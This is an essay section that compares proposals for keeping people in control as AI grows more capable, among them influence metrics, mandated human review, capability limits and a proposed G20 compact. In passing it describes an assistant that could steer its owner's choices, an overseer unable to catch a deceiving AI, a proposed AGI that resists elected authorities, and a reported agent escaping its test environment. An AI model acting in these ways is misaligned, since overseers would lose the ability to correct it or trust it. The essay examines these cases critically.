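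## Proposals for keeping people in charge, and whether they would

People can try to keep a say in how their society is run before deciding how much it matters. Researchers, AI companies and governments have proposed several ways to keep it, and three questions help compare them. Can people still set goals for their society and change them later? Do they understand enough to choose those goals sensibly? Could they take decisions back from AI without giving up more than they would accept? The answer to all three is no for the town in the opening example.

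### Measuring human influence

The town council lost control so slowly that no single budget looked like a turning point. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence so that people can notice a loss like this while they can still reverse it.

| Area | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major company decisions that AI mainly makes; how much AI systems spend unsupervised; how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people |
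| Culture | The share of popular content that people create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; how AI changes the way ideas spread; how well AI can persuade people or invent ideologies |
| Politics | The complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; how much elections and other democratic procedures affect results |

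Most of these figures measure how much AI does rather than how little people control. A company's board or the town's council could sign whatever its AI drafts and still report that people made every major decision. Another company might leave most decisions to AI and still be able to return to human managers within a month. The effect of elections on results comes closest to measuring control, but it is hard to estimate because nobody sees what would have happened if the vote had gone the other way.

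A council could test its influence by picking one small budget item at random each year, changing it by 5 percent, and recording what happened. The town accidentally ran a similar test eleven years ago, but the councillors restored the old figures instead of finding out why the budget had become so fragile.

AI companies have begun to publish narrower figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September 2026 at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Such figures help show whether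 people still direct AI research, but not whether a town that buys the resulting AI could manage without it.

Measurement requires little sacrifice compared with the other proposals, although a company that publishes its results when its rivals don't will show them something about how it works. Measurement also changes nothing unless somebody acts on the results.

### Limits on AI and stronger institutions

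Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI may do alone in some fields, and limit its right to own assets or trade in markets. Governments could also tax AI revenue and spend some of the money on keeping people involved in important work.

These limits would help most with taking decisions back. If the law had kept human planners in the town's food depots, the town could run the depots during a dispute with the systems. In the meantime, people would go without whatever AI would have done better, and the more they go without, the more they gain by evading the rule. Suppose a company can save $10 million a year by secretly letting AI decide, and inspectors catch one offender in ten each year. The fine would have to exceed $100 million before obeying the law was cheaper, or $200 million if better AI doubled the savings.

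A country that adopted such limits alone could fall behind, like the company that keeps human review while its rival drops it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might then be those whose people had the least influence. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

Other proposals aim to strengthen human institutions through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and rules requiring AI's work to be understandable. An AI delegate could keep up with other AI systems, but a citizen who left everything to her delegate would be no better placed than a satisfied owner who only reads reports. Requiring understandable work deals directly with people's ignorance. The drawback is that the best budget a council can understand may be worse than the best one an AI can write.

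Another of their suggestions, conditional prediction markets, might have helped the town's council. Traders would bet on how many food deliveries would fail next year if the council cut the storage site's budget, and separately on how many would fail if it didn't. The market would refund bets on the option the council rejected. If prices implied four failures with the cut and three without it, the councillors could estimate that the cut would cause one more failure, without having to trace any contracts.

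The council would have to read the prices carefully, because if traders expected it to make the cut only in a year when deliveries were already reliable, the cut would look safer than it was. The best traders would probably also be AI systems, so the council would get a forecast it couldn't explain. The town would still have more than it has now, because the council could check old forecasts against what happened.

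### Requiring a person to review decisions

Many laws are meant to keep people in charge by requiring an official to check a machine's decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid decisions made by an algorithm alone, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rest on the assumption that people can recognise an algorithm's mistakes.

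Green concluded from the research that people mostly can't do what these policies require. They tend to defer to automated advice even when it is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. The policies can then do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews it, and blame the same official when something goes wrong.

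Much of this evidence comes from risk scores and similar tools that were far simpler than AI in 2026. Newer systems can explain their outputs and answer questions, which may help reviewers find mistakes or may only make the mistakes more persuasive. Reviewers who lose skill because they no longer do the work themselves would find mistakes even harder to catch.

Careful review is also expensive. Suppose the town's systems make 100,000 decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one. The town would need about 1,040 reviewers working eight hours a day, or one resident in 38. At thirty seconds per decision it would need only 104, but they would have little time to do more than approve each one. If only one company or town paid for careful review, it would be slower and poorer than its neighbours.

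Green proposes that institutions, rather than individual reviewers, do most of the oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human review it planned would work. It could go ahead only after the public had examined and approved its case. People would be deciding something they are better able to judge, and they could refuse before they depended on the system. To keep the power to refuse, they would have to repeat the approval every few years and maintain a workable alternative. Otherwise a later vote would have only one practical answer, like the council's vote on the budget.

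### A company whose owner can't follow its work

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has yet offered a compelling picture of how very capable AI could fit into a society that people still direct. *What Success Might Look Like* tries to provide one. Its main character, Alice, runs a company whose AI, SuperMind, is far better than people at nearly everything. She can't understand the details of her company's research, yet the author describes her as "meaningfully in control".

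Each night Alice's assistant Bob, a copy of SuperMind, turns the company's latest research into interactive models. The next morning, Alice questions him for a few hours while he adjusts the models, until they have identified a few key decisions for her to think over at lunch. She doesn't need to know how a new technology works, only how it will affect the things she cares about, just as someone can tell that a kettle is broken without knowing how to build one.

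Bob supplies the explanations, so Alice's control depends on what keeps him honest. His training is meant to make him follow instructions and value honest feedback. AI systems from another company and Charlie, a human liaison officer, also question him about his plans, but the author concedes that Charlie could never catch an AI that intended to deceive him. A human-led international institution sets the core values of nearly all powerful AI systems and can change them later.

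The stated assumptions are that people have solved the technical side of alignment and that no country is planning a war. Under these assumptions, Alice and the institution can set and reset goals, and she understands the consequences of her choices about as well as anyone could. But by this time people do almost nothing important without AI, and they can no longer force it to do anything "off-script". They can change its values only because it accepts the change, just as someone can walk through Pettit's open door only while the doorkeeper allows it.

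Alice differs from the town's councillors only if her decisions at lunch affect what happens. If Bob arranges his models so that she always picks what he would have picked, she has no more influence than the councillors. One test would be to have assistants from rival companies independently present the same choice to several people in her position. If people's decisions depended mostly on which assistant had briefed them, the assistants would be controlling those decisions.

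This kind of control takes effort. If Alice stopped paying attention, the AI systems would still run her company well for a long time, but the author expects the whole arrangement to fail eventually if everyone in her position did the same. A rival who skipped the morning briefings could move faster, so the international institution would also have to police skipped briefings. A single country that set up such a system would face delays that it couldn't stop other countries from avoiding.

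### AI that serves society instead of its operators

Alice's obedient AI also gives her great power over everyone else. The philosopher Simon Friederich warned that aligned AGI could let its operators dominate humanity. He proposes an AGI that doesn't simply obey whoever runs it. Liberal democracies would develop it as a project shared between generations. The AGI would help meet people's needs, respect their rights, fit into democratic institutions and resist anyone who tried to take it over. Friederich compares it to a university, whose norms protect it from powerful outsiders, and to a constitutional court.

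He calls this arrangement symbiosis because the AI would have some goals of its own, which people would go along with in return for its help. He can't predict these goals, but one of his examples is a preference about whether people live in big cities.

Friederich's proposed AI would be a good defence against a dictator, because it would refuse his orders, but a weaker one against custodial dependence, because an AI strong enough to resist a dictator could also resist an elected council. It would also be designed to make its successors resist takeover. Citizens who dislike a court's rulings can amend the constitution, but a later generation that wanted a different arrangement might have to convince the AI that the change wasn't a takeover. People could still set the goals that it recognised as legitimate. The proposal doesn't explain how they would understand the AI well enough to argue with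 it, or how they would manage without it.

A democracy that built such an AI alone would give up an obedient tool while its rivals kept theirs. Friederich argues that if undemocratic countries can join the project on their own terms, it will protect rights less well, but if they can't, they will build their own AI systems. He suggests that democracies could offer a share in rapid economic growth to countries that accept democratic norms. This offer would work best if democracies developed AGI first, and he accepts that hurrying makes misaligned AI more likely. He now thinks development may have to slow radically.

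### Joining minds with AI

In the 2025 interview in which he described the owner who only reads reports, Sutskever reluctantly suggested that people could become part AI through a much more advanced version of Neuralink's brain implants. The owner would then understand whatever her AI understood, so she would be fully involved in its work.

If brain implants could let people share an AI's understanding, they would give people more understanding than any of the other proposals. Present implants can help a paralysed person move a cursor, but that is very far from helping someone understand a town's contracts. Even with a perfect implant, it would be unclear who was deciding. If the AI did 99 percent of the thinking, the person might experience its conclusions as her own and have no basis for disagreeing with them. She would also understand only what her own AI understood, while the town's budget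 results from dealings among thousands of systems.

A person with an implant would find it harder to take decisions back from the AI than people do now, because switching off the implant would remove her understanding along with the AI. She would also have to accept surgery and trust the implant's maker with her thoughts.

Unlike most of the other proposals, this one would put people who refused it at a disadvantage. Those who joined with AI first would be more capable than their neighbours, who would then feel pressure to follow. Someone who declined could end up as powerless beside the people with implants as the town's residents are beside their systems.

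### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

If people can't keep up with AI, AI companies could stop it from getting so far ahead. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They described almost exactly the town's problem when they wrote that, even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

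*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports two proposed principles. AI companies should agree on limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do.

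OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, taken before any further training. Lower scores are better, and companies often report the score's logarithm, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment rose only from 37 to 47 percent. A small change in the score can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do.

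Four days later, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own index of capability, so a limit on loss would not distinguish between them. Companies that reached the limit could keep improving their models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

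Each company also measures loss on its own code, so their scores aren't comparable. These are good objections to the metric, but companies could address them by using a wider set of tests and outside evaluators, whom Kaplan also favours.

A well-measured limit on superintelligence could help people understand what they are choosing, by keeping AI's work simple enough for them to check, but it would do much less to stop them becoming dependent on AI. The doctors in the earlier example lost their skill by relying on a system only somewhat more accurate than they were, and the limit would not rule out a system like that.

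People would also wait longer for discoveries that more capable AI could have made, including treatments for diseases. A company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal so far has neither a numerical limit nor an inspector, though the criticism would be unfair to an agreement that had both.

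### What governments have promised

On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails for it:

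1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A promise to control AI systems is different from a promise that people will control the direction of their society. Engineers might be able to correct or switch off each of the town's systems individually while the council still couldn't change the budget. People might also be able to direct their society without controlling AI directly, if Chin and colleagues are right that they can achieve their goals that way.

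Burnham's guardrails are mostly about AI systems and the companies that develop them. The first guardrail could cover the town's problem if "step in" meant changing what the whole society does, but a government could also satisfy it by putting an off switch on each system. Burnham said elected governments must shape AI's future, but he didn't say how they would keep the ability to run a country without AI.

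OpenAI's promise is wider, since Altman and Brockman want people to keep control of humanity's future. Their proposed test for the first limit doesn't cover all of that, because people could monitor every model perfectly and still be unable to do without the models.

Britain's firm commitments so far fall short of guaranteeing permanent control. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the government's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion. The latest budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. No government could honestly guarantee more at present. Faisal reports that the institute's leaders told Burnham in a letter that nobody knows how to make sure an AI model consistently does what its developers intend. They also wrote that current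 safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The compact is still only a plan. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Strict rules could delay useful products, and a country that imposed them alone might lose AI companies to other countries.

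A government that promised to keep people in control of society's direction could commit to being able to run food supplies, water and hospitals for a month without AI, and prove it with regular drills. It would have to pay for stockpiles, manual controls and people who stay in practice, and some services would be worse during the drills. Rival countries that didn't prepare could invest that money instead. But the protection wouldn't depend on a treaty. Even if no other country had prepared, the government would have a month to argue with its AI systems or change them.
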